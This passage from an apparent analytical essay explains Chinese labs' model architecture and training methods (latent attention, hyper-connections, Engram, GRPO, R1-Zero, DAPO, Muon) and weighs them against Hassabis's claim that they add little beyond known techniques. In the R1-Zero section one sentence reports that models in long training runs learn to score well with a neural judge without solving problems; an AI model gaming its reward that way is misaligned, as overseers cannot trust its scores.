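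$$2\times 128\times 128=32{,}768$$

numbers per token in every layer. Latent attention stores 576, in three steps:

1. The model multiplies the token's representation, a list of 7,168 numbers, by a learned matrix that reduces it to 512 numbers. This shorter list is the latent vector.
2. The model stores the latent vector, plus a key of 64 numbers that carries the token's position.
3. When a later token looks back, other learned matrices turn the latent vector into 128 different keys and 128 different values.

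Expanding every stored vector again for each new token would be slow, but some simple algebra avoids it. If c is the latent vector, W the matrix that expands it into a key, and q a query, the attention score is

$$q^{T}(Wc)=(W^{T}q)^{T}c$$

The model can transform the query once and compare it directly with all the stored vectors. Rotary position embedding would prevent this, because it rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position, and no single fixed matrix can include a different rotation for every word. DeepSeek therefore rotates only the separate 64-number key that all the heads share, as the survey *DeepSeek* (2025) describes.

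The 57-fold saving is relative to storing full keys and values, which few developers still did by 2024. Google researchers had already proposed two methods that store less. In multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer published in 2019, all the heads share one key and one value. In grouped-query attention, from 2023, each group of heads shares one key and one value. The table compares the methods for heads of the same size as V3's.

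| Method | Numbers stored per token per layer | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full keys and values | 32,768 | 512 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, eight groups | 2,048 | 32 GB |
| Latent attention | 576 | 9 GB |
| Multi-query attention | 256 | 4 GB |

The last column assumes 61 layers and two bytes per number. Latent attention needs 3.6 times less memory than the eight-group version, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its next generation of models, treats as a common choice. Multi-query attention needs even less memory, but sharing keys among too many heads can make a model less accurate. DeepSeek found that latent attention performed about as well as full attention.

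*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains the mathematics behind DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention as replacing one large matrix with the product of two thin ones, which engineers had long done to save space. DeepSeek's contribution was to compress the keys and values together and to make this work with rotary embedding.

Latent attention probably meets (b), since no other lab is known to have used it first. It arguably meets (d) too. Its 3.6-fold memory saving came a year after grouped-query attention, which is somewhat faster than the general trend of 2.1 to 2.8 times a year, although that trend is for training. Anyone can check the saving because DeepSeek published the weights.

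Western labs have made limited use of latent attention, as far as outsiders can tell. Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025 with a design very close to V3's, but Mistral is not a frontier lab. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, from August 2025, still used grouped-query attention. OpenAI may have thought latent attention wasn't worth the trouble, or it may keep its best methods for its closed models.

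### Many small experts

V3 also has an unusual mixture-of-experts design. Google did most of the groundwork for this too. Shazeer and his colleagues described the modern form of mixture-of-experts layers in 2017, and Google's GShard later used them in very large transformers.

DeepSeek divided the experts in its mixture-of-experts layers into many smaller ones and runs some of them for every token. In V3, each of these layers has one shared expert, which always runs, and 256 others, from which the model picks eight for each token. The shared expert can learn what nearly all text requires, so the others don't each have to learn it.

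Smaller experts allow many more combinations for the same amount of computation. If V3 picked two of 64 experts, each four times as large, it would have 2,016 possible pairs. It instead picks eight of 256, which gives about 410 trillion combinations and lets the model fit its mixture of experts much more closely to the token.

A mixture of experts can go wrong in training if a few experts receive most of the tokens. Those experts then improve faster and attract even more tokens, while the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead picks the experts with the highest values of

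$$s_i+b_i$$

where s is how well expert i suits the token and b is a correction. After each training step, the program lowers b by 0.001 if the expert received too many tokens and raises it by 0.001 if it received too few. The correction affects only which experts run. The weight given to each one's output still depends on s.

DeepSeek tested this by training pairs of models that differed only in the balancing method. In the larger pair, with 229 billion parameters each, the model trained without the penalty solved 74.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 70.7 per cent for the other. It also solved more programming problems (46.3 per cent against 40.2) but did slightly worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.2 against 68.3).

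In experiments on smaller models, however, DeepSeek got equally good results with a penalty applied to a whole batch of texts at once, so removing the penalty may not be what helped. The benefit seems to come from not forcing each text to use all the experts equally, which lets the experts specialise. V3 also keeps a very small penalty on each text as a precaution.

Meta adopted a shared expert in its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Mistral Large 3 follows DeepSeek's design more fully. Even so, this work fits Hassabis's phrase "known techniques" better than latent attention does. It helped make V3 cheap, which counts towards (d), but the comparison with Llama 3.1 exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage. That model ran all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while Google's Gemini models were already mixtures of experts.

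### Sparse attention

Latent attention reduces the data stored for each token, but the model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. Sparse attention skips most of those comparisons. OpenAI published an early version in 2019, in which a fixed pattern determined which earlier tokens each new token was compared with.

DeepSeek's researchers published Native Sparse Attention in February 2025, days after Hassabis said in Paris that he saw no new "silver bullet". The method lets a model learn, from the start of training, which parts of a text to attend to. DeepSeek reported that it let a model generate text up to 11.6 times as fast when working with 64,000 tokens. Later that year, the company used a simpler design, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in its V3.2 model.

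This simpler design relies on a small network called the lightning indexer. For the current token t, it gives each earlier position s a score:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_h w_{t,h}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,h}\cdot k_s)$$

Here q and k are the indexer's own short queries and keys, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and w weights each of the indexer's heads. The main attention step then runs only on the positions with the highest scores. In the smaller version of DeepSeek V4, for example, the layers that use the indexer select 512 entries, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). The indexer still scans the whole text, so doubling the text's length still quadruples the number of comparisons, but each comparison takes far less computation.

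The selection isn't perfect. In the same paper's tests on V4, accuracy rose from 79.1 per cent with the ordinary indexer to 82.1 per cent when the model first marked parts of the text as relevant and the indexer searched only those.

Sparse attention makes a good case for (d) but a weaker one for (b) or (c). Google had offered a model that could take in a million tokens since February 2024. The company must have either had an efficient method of its own or been willing to pay for an inefficient one, and outsiders don't know which.

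### Linear attention and Kimi K3

Moonshot has gone further, replacing attention in most layers with something closer to the recurrent networks that came before the transformer. The idea follows from leaving out the softmax function. The output for a query q is then a sum over all the earlier tokens j, which one can rearrange:

$$\sum_j (q\cdot k_j)\,v_j=\Big(\sum_j v_jk_j^{T}\Big)q=Sq$$

The model only has to store the table S, which stays the same size however long the text is, and can discard the individual keys and values. This is called linear attention because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square.

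S is a running summary, and it has the weakness of all running summaries: as the model adds more to it, the older contents blur. One remedy is to store only what the summary gets wrong:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{T}$$

S_{t−1}k_t is the value the summary already returns for the new key. If it differs from the new value, the model corrects the entry by a fraction β of the difference.

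Researchers in Europe and the United States had developed both linear attention and this correction by 2021, and a team from MIT and Nvidia later added a way to forget old information. In October 2025 Moonshot published Kimi Linear, which controls forgetting separately for different parts of the summary. It uses three layers of this kind for every layer of DeepSeek's latent attention, so the model can still look up exact details from far back. Only one layer in four has a cache that grows with the text, and Moonshot reported that this cuts cache memory by up to 75 per cent. Moonshot also reported writing up to six times as fast with a million tokens of text, and better results than latent attention alone.

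Moonshot tested Kimi Linear on a model with 48 billion parameters, and many designs that work at that size fail in larger models. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, also uses a hybrid of linear and ordinary attention. Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher at New York University, singled out this part of the design because it lets the model process a lot of data with less memory. Steve Hou, head of research at the data company Silicon Data, told them the model contains "genuine algorithmic innovations".

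Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, called K3 a "good model" but thought it "doesn't really change anything" about the economics of computing. A model that large needs racks of Nvidia's best chips, which cost $4 million to $6 million per rack. He has a point about who can afford to run K3, but efficient attention saves money on long texts, not on the memory needed to hold 2.8 trillion parameters.

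These three were taking part in the wider debate about K3, not answering Hassabis. K3 came out six months after the podcast, so it can't show that he was wrong in January. Kimi Linear can count as evidence against what he said then, but it is hard to say whether the leading labs lacked anything like it. Nvidia had also built models that mix attention with recurrent layers, so the case for (b) depends on Moonshot's particular forgetting mechanism. K3 does at least suggest that the overall approach works at a very large scale.

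### Hyper-connections

Two weeks before the podcast, DeepSeek published a change to the residual connection. In an ordinary transformer, residual connections form a single stream of information that runs through all the layers. Researchers at ByteDance proposed hyper-connections in 2024, which widen this to several parallel streams:

$$X_{l+1}=B\,X_l+C\,F(A\,X_l)$$

X contains the streams (four in DeepSeek's experiments), and F is the layer. A combines the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the streams with each other. The model learns A, B and C.

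B causes the trouble because the signal passes through a new version of it at every layer. If each of 60 mixing steps made the signal 14 per cent stronger, it would end up about 2,600 times as strong. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in a model with 27 billion parameters, where the combined mixing amplified signals by up to 3,000 times. The model's prediction error also jumped at around the 12,000th training step.

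They fixed this by requiring B to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to one. For example, if two streams have values 10 and 20, and each keeps 70 per cent of its own value and takes 30 per cent of the other's, the new values are 13 and 17. Information has moved between the streams, but the total is still 30. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the mixing preserves the total however many layers there are. To build the matrix, the program makes all the entries positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The resulting sums are only approximately one, but the largest amplification fell from about 3,000 to 1.6.

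The table gives the scores of three 27-billion-parameter models that differ only in their connections.

| Benchmark | Ordinary residual connections | Hyper-connections | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

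Most of the improvement comes from ByteDance's original idea. DeepSeek's main contribution was to make it stable enough for large models and fast enough to be practical. Widening the stream fourfold slows training because much more data has to move in and out of memory. DeepSeek rewrote the low-level programs and cut the extra training time to 6.7 per cent.

Other researchers soon built on this work. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) accepts that DeepSeek's constraint restores stability but finds that it limits what the model can express. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) describes a more exact way to enforce the constraint, which did slightly better in a small image-recognition test. In November, *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proposed training different streams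 for different purposes.

Hyper-connections are one of the better candidates for (b) because they improve the model itself, not just its running costs. Both the original idea and the fix came from Chinese companies, one of which Hassabis had named the most capable in China. But it is unknown whether the leading labs already had something as good, and in January 2026 nobody outside DeepSeek had had time to test the fix on a large model.

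### Engram

In January 2026 DeepSeek and researchers from Peking University published a paper on a component called Engram. A transformer has no simple way to look something up. When it reads a name such as "Alexander the Great", it uses several early layers to work out that these tokens belong together and whom they refer to, and it repeats the work every time the name appears. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, give the model a very large table in which it can look up short sequences of tokens:

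1. The program first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23 per cent.
2. It takes the last few tokens and converts them into row numbers with a hash function, a fixed formula that always gives the same result for the same input. It uses several formulas, because two different phrases will sometimes land on the same row.
3. It fetches the lists of numbers stored in those rows, which the model learned in training.
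4. The model compares them with its current representation of the text and multiplies the result by a number between zero and one. If the stored information doesn't fit the context, this number is close to zero.
5. It adds what is left to the stream of information running through the layers.

The researchers then varied how a fixed number of parameters was split between experts and the memory table, keeping the computation per token the same. In the best models, 20 to 25 per cent of the inactive parameters were in the table. Models with no table or too large a table did worse. In the larger of the two experiments, the prediction error fell from 1.7248 to 1.7109.

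They also compared two 27-billion-parameter models, one with Engram and one without. As expected, the model with Engram scored higher on the knowledge test MMLU, by 3.4 points. But it also scored 5.0 points higher on the reasoning test BBH and 3.0 points higher on a programming test. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the early layers no longer have to piece together familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network for reasoning. On a test of finding several facts hidden in a long text, the model with Engram scored 97.0, compared with 84.2 for the one without.

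Engram also needs less of the expensive memory on AI chips. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows in advance from its ordinary memory. Storing a table of 100 billion parameters there slowed the model by less than 3 per cent. This would help any lab, especially one that can't buy the best chips.

Looking up short sequences of words is one of the oldest ideas in language modelling, and Cheng and colleagues present Engram as a modern version of it. Google researchers had published a related method, SCONE, in 2025, which makes (b) less certain, though SCONE needed an additional model and extra training computation. Engram was also only a research result when Hassabis spoke, and no major model used it yet.

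### What DeepSeek used in its 2026 models

DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, used the stabilised hyper-connections in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which suggests that they work beyond small experiments. DeepSeek left Engram for later and replaced latent attention with two new kinds of attention that alternate between layers.

Both compress the cache by storing one entry for several tokens. In one kind, each entry covers a few tokens, and the lightning indexer selects which entries to read. In the other, each entry covers many more tokens, and the model reads every entry. In the smaller V4 model, these entries cover 128 tokens each, so a million tokens take up fewer than 8,000 entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because these usually matter most for predicting the next word. All the heads share the same entries, which is Shazeer's multi-query attention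 from 2019.

With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the cache that V3.2 needs. DeepSeek puts the cache of the V4 models at about 2 per cent of what common grouped-query attention would need. A drawback of the compression is that V4 becomes noticeably worse at finding details in a text beyond 128,000 tokens. On one test of this ability with a million tokens, V4 Pro did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro but worse than Claude Opus 4.6, so closed labs could also handle texts of this length well.

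DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September, changed the design again. It has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion run for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, according to DeepSeek (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了* that the upper 20 of the model's 40 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of the 20th layer. Most of the prompt therefore only has to pass through the lower 20 layers, which nearly halves the computation for reading a long text. This matters a great deal for agents, which keep reading the results of the tools they use.

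Some of the upper layers also reuse other layers' cache or their choice of what to read. The cache takes up a quarter of the chip memory of the previous generation's, and 量子位 reports that it is 437 times smaller than in DeepSeek's first model. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists Engram and a faster version of hyper-connections among the model's components. DeepSeek started sending V4 Pro's traffic to the smaller model four days after releasing it.

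*Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), by other researchers, describes the split design as novel, but also as a descendant of earlier models that divide their layers similarly. The best known is YOCO, which researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University published in 2024. The 2026 paper adds that the split saves no cache memory by itself, so DeepSeek's cache savings must come from the changes to attention. The pseudonymous blogger zartbot, in *DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash* (2026), thought the changes were large enough for DeepSeek to have called the model V5.

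V4 and V4.1 came too late to count against what Hassabis said in January. They do show that DeepSeek's recent papers contained ideas worth using in its main products. But a company's use of its own inventions is weaker evidence than a competitor's, and none of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic has said that it uses hyper-connections or Engram.

### Refining the transformer without replacing it

Hassabis's defenders can reply that all of these techniques refine the transformer rather than replace it. DeepSeek itself describes V3 as still within the transformer framework and says that V4 retains the architecture. Kimi Linear departs furthest from the transformer of these designs, but it still uses ordinary attention in a quarter of its layers.

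The reply is right about (a), but using it to defend the broader claim would also imply that Western labs haven't innovated, since they haven't replaced the transformer either.

The better reply is about size. One can get a rough idea of what Engram is worth from a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, which says that prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05. By that rule, the improvement from 1.7248 to 1.7109 equals

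$$\left(\frac{1.7248}{1.7109}\right)^{1/0.05}\approx 1.18$$

or 18 per cent more compute. The rule is crude, and the true figure could be several times higher. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was worth 8 to 29 times as much compute as a recurrent network even in small models. The memory savings are much larger than 18 per cent, but they make a model cheaper to run on long texts and don't by themselves make it more capable.

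Small improvements can add up. V4.1-Flash differs from the 2017 transformer in how it encodes position, what it stores, which words it processes, how its layers connect and where it stores knowledge. Together, these changes probably greatly affect what DeepSeek can afford to offer, but they haven't taken it past the frontier. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning, so the design work seems mostly to have helped it stay close with fewer chips.

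Latent attention is the best counterexample to what Hassabis said in January 2026. By then it was well over a year old, DeepSeek had used it in several large models, and a Western developer had copied it. Hassabis was probably wrong if he meant that no Chinese lab had found a useful technique that the leading labs lacked, unless a leading lab had kept the same idea secret. If he meant an invention that other labs had to adopt to keep up, none of these designs qualified, since OpenAI released a strong open-weight model in August 2025 without latent attention.

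## Chinese training methods cited against the claim

Chinese labs have influenced how other developers train their models much more visibly than how they design them. Researchers around the world adopted the method behind DeepSeek's R1 within months. This makes R1 the obvious counterexample to Hassabis's argument, though OpenAI had a reasoning model first, which weakens the example.

### Group relative policy optimization

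DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had published in February 2024. GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and which became the usual way to apply reinforcement learning to language models.

Both algorithms give a correct answer more credit on a hard question than on an easy one by comparing its reward with the expected reward. PPO gets the expected reward from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the final reward from the text so far. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of reasoning, because the model being trained may later correct a mistake.

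Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, got rid of the value model. Their program has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward as the expectation. If the rewards for G answers are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose that the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

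A right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other answers are right. If only one answer out of 16 were right, its advantage would be 3.87. But if the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far a single update can go. For each token, training tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

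Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and "clip" limits ρ to the stated range. With ε at its usual value of 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20 per cent in one round brings no further gain. A separate penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

Shao and colleagues tested GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, using about 144,000 mathematics questions and 64 answers to each. The model's score rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on a set of school problems and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on harder competition problems. It also rose from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent on a Chinese test, although all the training questions were in English.

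PPO might have done almost as well as GRPO. In a later comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek found that PPO did considerably worse with the usual settings but nearly caught up after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit is therefore saving memory and tuning effort, which counts towards meaning (d), a known ability at lower cost. Using other answers as the point of comparison wasn't entirely new, since researchers in Amsterdam had proposed a closely related method in 2019.

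### R1-Zero and training by reward alone

Before R1, developers usually trained a model on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek suspected that human solutions might limit a model, partly because they tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that help people solve hard problems. It therefore skipped this stage for R1-Zero and applied GRPO directly to the base version of V3.

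DeepSeek instructed the model only to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers. The model received two kinds of reward, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers. A program checked each answer against the known solution or by running test cases. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge because models in long training runs tend to find ways to score well with such a judge without solving the problem.

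Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. Over 10,400 steps the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, which kept getting longer although DeepSeek did not reward length. The model increasingly went back over its work and tried alternatives, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. The run raised its score on the 2024 competition problems from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

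R1-Zero's answers, however, were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek turned the model into a usable product in four further stages, and Guo and colleagues report the scores after each stage.

| Stage | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024, %) | Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond, %) | Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | Preferred as an assistant (AlpacaEval 2.0, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
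| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
| Base model trained on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| Training on about 800,000 selected examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
| Final reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was already almost as good as R1 at mathematics and better at science. The later training stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use, though they also helped a great deal with programming. DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, accepting slightly worse performance to make the output more readable.

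### How much reinforcement learning adds

DeepSeek describes R1-Zero as developing its reasoning strategies by itself. A sceptic can reply that the base model could already reason and that training only made its reasoning more reliable.

One way to test this is to give both models many attempts at each problem and count the problems that they solve at least once. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

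$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem on 5 per cent of attempts has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate from 5 to 80 per cent, the model becomes far more useful, but the base model could already solve the problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in mathematics, programming and vision. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Training seems to have made the models concentrate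 on approaches that usually worked and abandon those that worked only occasionally.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since a model with enough attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had answered correctly. On the school problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest questions it had answered. A full set of programming tests is also very difficult to pass by guessing.

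DeepSeek itself had noticed the same pattern. When Shao and colleagues tested their first GRPO model, they found that training made its most frequent answer correct more often but did not increase the share of problems it could solve given many attempts. They thought the gain came from bringing out correct answers more consistently "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities".

These results may not apply fully to R1-Zero. Many of the models Yue and colleagues tested had trained on fairly easy mathematics problems, and R1-Zero was about twenty times as large as the largest model they tested. Yue and colleagues think that longer training and better exploration could take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, can do this.

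Even so, the base model matters a lot. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who reviewed the Nature paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that there is "no learning signal whatsoever" if every guess is wrong. V3 had to be able to solve some of the problems before the method could work. DeepSeek says V3's training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many worked chains of reasoning, and that this helped. R1-Zero learned without human examples only in its last stage of training.

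This makes R1-Zero less like the systems that made Hassabis's lab famous. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started from random play and learned Go without any human games, while R1-Zero started from a model trained on much of the web. But o1 was also a language model, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI's training avoided the same limit.

### What R1 added after o1

It is largely right to describe R1 as both a successful imitation and the first public account of how to build a reasoning model.

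OpenAI had shown four months earlier that reinforcement learning could produce a much better reasoner, and Google had released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024. R1 was therefore not an innovation in sense (c), being first to a capability. It probably wasn't one in sense (b) either, since at least one leading lab already had a technique that achieved the same result. OpenAI's technique may have been different, but nobody outside the company can check.

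Part of R1's method had already been published. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, described a method that rewarded a model for answers a program could check. But it used this only as a finishing step after ordinary training, and the method did not produce long, self-correcting reasoning. Moonshot published an account of its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same month as R1. DeepSeek's distinctive result was that a large base model could learn long, self-correcting reasoning from such rewards without any worked solutions.

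Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Nature in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said that R1 had "kick-started a revolution". By then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times.

Hassabis is right that DeepSeek used "known techniques", but his complaint undervalues the experiment. Reinforcement learning, PPO and automatic checking were all public, and anyone with a strong base model could have combined them. Most researchers outside a few companies did not know that doing so at this scale would work. The result was an important discovery for them, although probably not for OpenAI. Since Hassabis asks whether Chinese labs have gone beyond the frontier, R1 does not refute him, but it is good evidence that a Chinese lab could do original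 experimental work on a question whose answer was secret.

### DAPO and GSPO

Other labs found that DeepSeek's account of R1 was incomplete. Researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and got only 30 per cent of the 2024 competition problems right, while DeepSeek had reached 47 per cent with the same base model. *DAPO* (March 2025) describes the changes they made to surpass DeepSeek's score. The table shows their score as they added each change.

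| Version | Score on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that the length limit cut off | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Add a gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
| Give every token the same weight | 42 |
| Drop questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

The second change loosens the limit on each update. With the limit, ε, at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to about 1.2 per cent in one round, while a token at 90 per cent has no effective limit. The model therefore settles on phrases that were already likely and stops exploring others. ByteDance's team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one unchanged.

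The last change deals with the zero advantages described above. As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly on every attempt, and these questions contribute nothing to training. DAPO keeps drawing questions until it has a full batch of ones that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. DAPO reached 50 per cent in half the training steps DeepSeek had needed to reach 47.

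DeepSeek seems to have known about the first of these problems. In the fuller account of R1, DeepSeek gives the limit ε as 10 for one stage of training, fifty times the usual value, and credits the researcher Zhibin Gou with showing that a large limit helps. So ByteDance probably had to rediscover some tricks that DeepSeek already had. ByteDance released its code and data as well as its method, which made DAPO easier for other labs to use.

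Alibaba's Qwen team changed another part of the algorithm. Updates can become unstable in mixture-of-experts models, because after a small change to the weights the model may send the same token to different experts and give it a very different probability. The ratios ρ for single tokens then jump around. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, replaces them with one ratio for the whole answer:

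$$s=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

where T is the number of tokens. If three tokens have ratios of 2, 0.5 and 1, then s is 1, and the program treats the answer as no more or less likely than before. GRPO would have reacted to the first two tokens separately. The Qwen team reports that GSPO is more stable and efficient than GRPO and credits it with much of the improvement in its Qwen3 models at the time.

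GSPO may work for a different reason than its inventors thought. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports nearly the same results on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without weighting the answers by s, which suggests that the benefit comes from limiting updates for whole answers. *HISPO* (2026) points out that GSPO can't distinguish between the parts of a long chain of reasoning, because it treats the chain as a single unit.

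None of these changes is very big. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and found only small differences in how well they brought out what the base model could do. This seems to conflict with DAPO's rise from 30 to 50 per cent, but the two experiments measured different things. DAPO and GSPO probably make long training runs less likely to collapse, so the model can keep improving for longer.

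### Training V3 with eight-bit numbers

DeepSeek also made pre-training cheaper by storing numbers less precisely, in eight bits rather than the 16 most labs used. A chip can do up to twice as many multiplications in the same time with eight-bit numbers, but each number can take at most 256 different values, so rounding errors can ruin the training.

Very large values cause the most trouble. If a list contains one number a thousand times bigger than the rest, a scale wide enough to include it will round many of the others to zero. V3's training program divides the lists into groups of 128 numbers and gives each group its own scale, so an extreme value affects only the others in its group. It also adds up long sums at higher precision and keeps the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In DeepSeek's trials, the prediction error differed from that of ordinary training by no more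 than 0.25 per cent.

DeepSeek presented V3 as the first demonstration that training with eight-bit numbers works for an extremely large model. Inflection, an American start-up, had announced in 2023 that it had trained its Inflection-2 model with eight-bit numbers, but it didn't publish a detailed method. Nvidia built eight-bit arithmetic into its H100 chips in 2022, and Western chip companies had already agreed on formats that give small groups of numbers their own scales. DeepSeek made the approach work on H800s, which were not designed for such fine groups, and published how. This is a good example of (d), although eight-bit numbers account for only part of V3's low cost.

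### Moonshot and the Muon optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns the measured errors into changes to a model's weights. For years nearly every lab used one called AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. In late 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan introduced Muon, which treats a whole table of weights together. One can write any table of proposed changes as

$$M=U\Sigma V^{T}$$

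where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ contains the size of the change in each direction. Muon replaces M with roughly UVᵀ, which makes all the sizes equal. If the proposed change is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, AdamW's rule may leave the second almost untouched, while Muon moves the model equally far in both. It can therefore learn from weak but useful signals. A short series of multiplications gives a good enough approximation, so the program never has to calculate U and V.

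Jordan and his collaborators had shown that Muon worked on small models. *MuonAll* (2025) summarises two changes that Moonshot made in February 2025 to use it on larger ones. Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the updates for different tables of weights. It used this version to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and estimated that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW for the same result.

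It was still unclear whether Muon would work for the largest models. In *Dion* (2025), published that April, Microsoft researchers considered a training run as large as that of Llama 3 405B. In theory, Muon should add only 0.5 per cent to the computation, but the existing version for many chips, Moonshot's, repeated much of the work on different chips. The researchers proposed their own optimizer as an alternative.

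In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon. At that size the attention scores had sometimes grown so large that training became unstable. To prevent this, Moonshot checked the largest score in each attention head after every update and, if it was above 100, shrank the weights that produce the queries and keys. Moonshot reported that it then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the error.

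Hassabis could fairly call this "scaling out what's known today", because the central idea was American. Jordan later joined OpenAI, so the company had little need to learn about Muon from Moonshot. But Moonshot took a risk that few companies would have taken, since a failure late in a run of that size wastes a lot of computing time. The details of its method for limiting the scores were new, though researchers at Google and elsewhere had already limited them in other ways.

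### Western labs that use these methods

Several Western developers adopted GRPO soon after R1 came out. Microsoft used it for its small reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus in April 2025, and Nvidia used it for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Mistral used it that June to train its first reasoning model, Magistral. Mistral also adopted DAPO's higher upper limit and dropped questions whose answers all scored the same.

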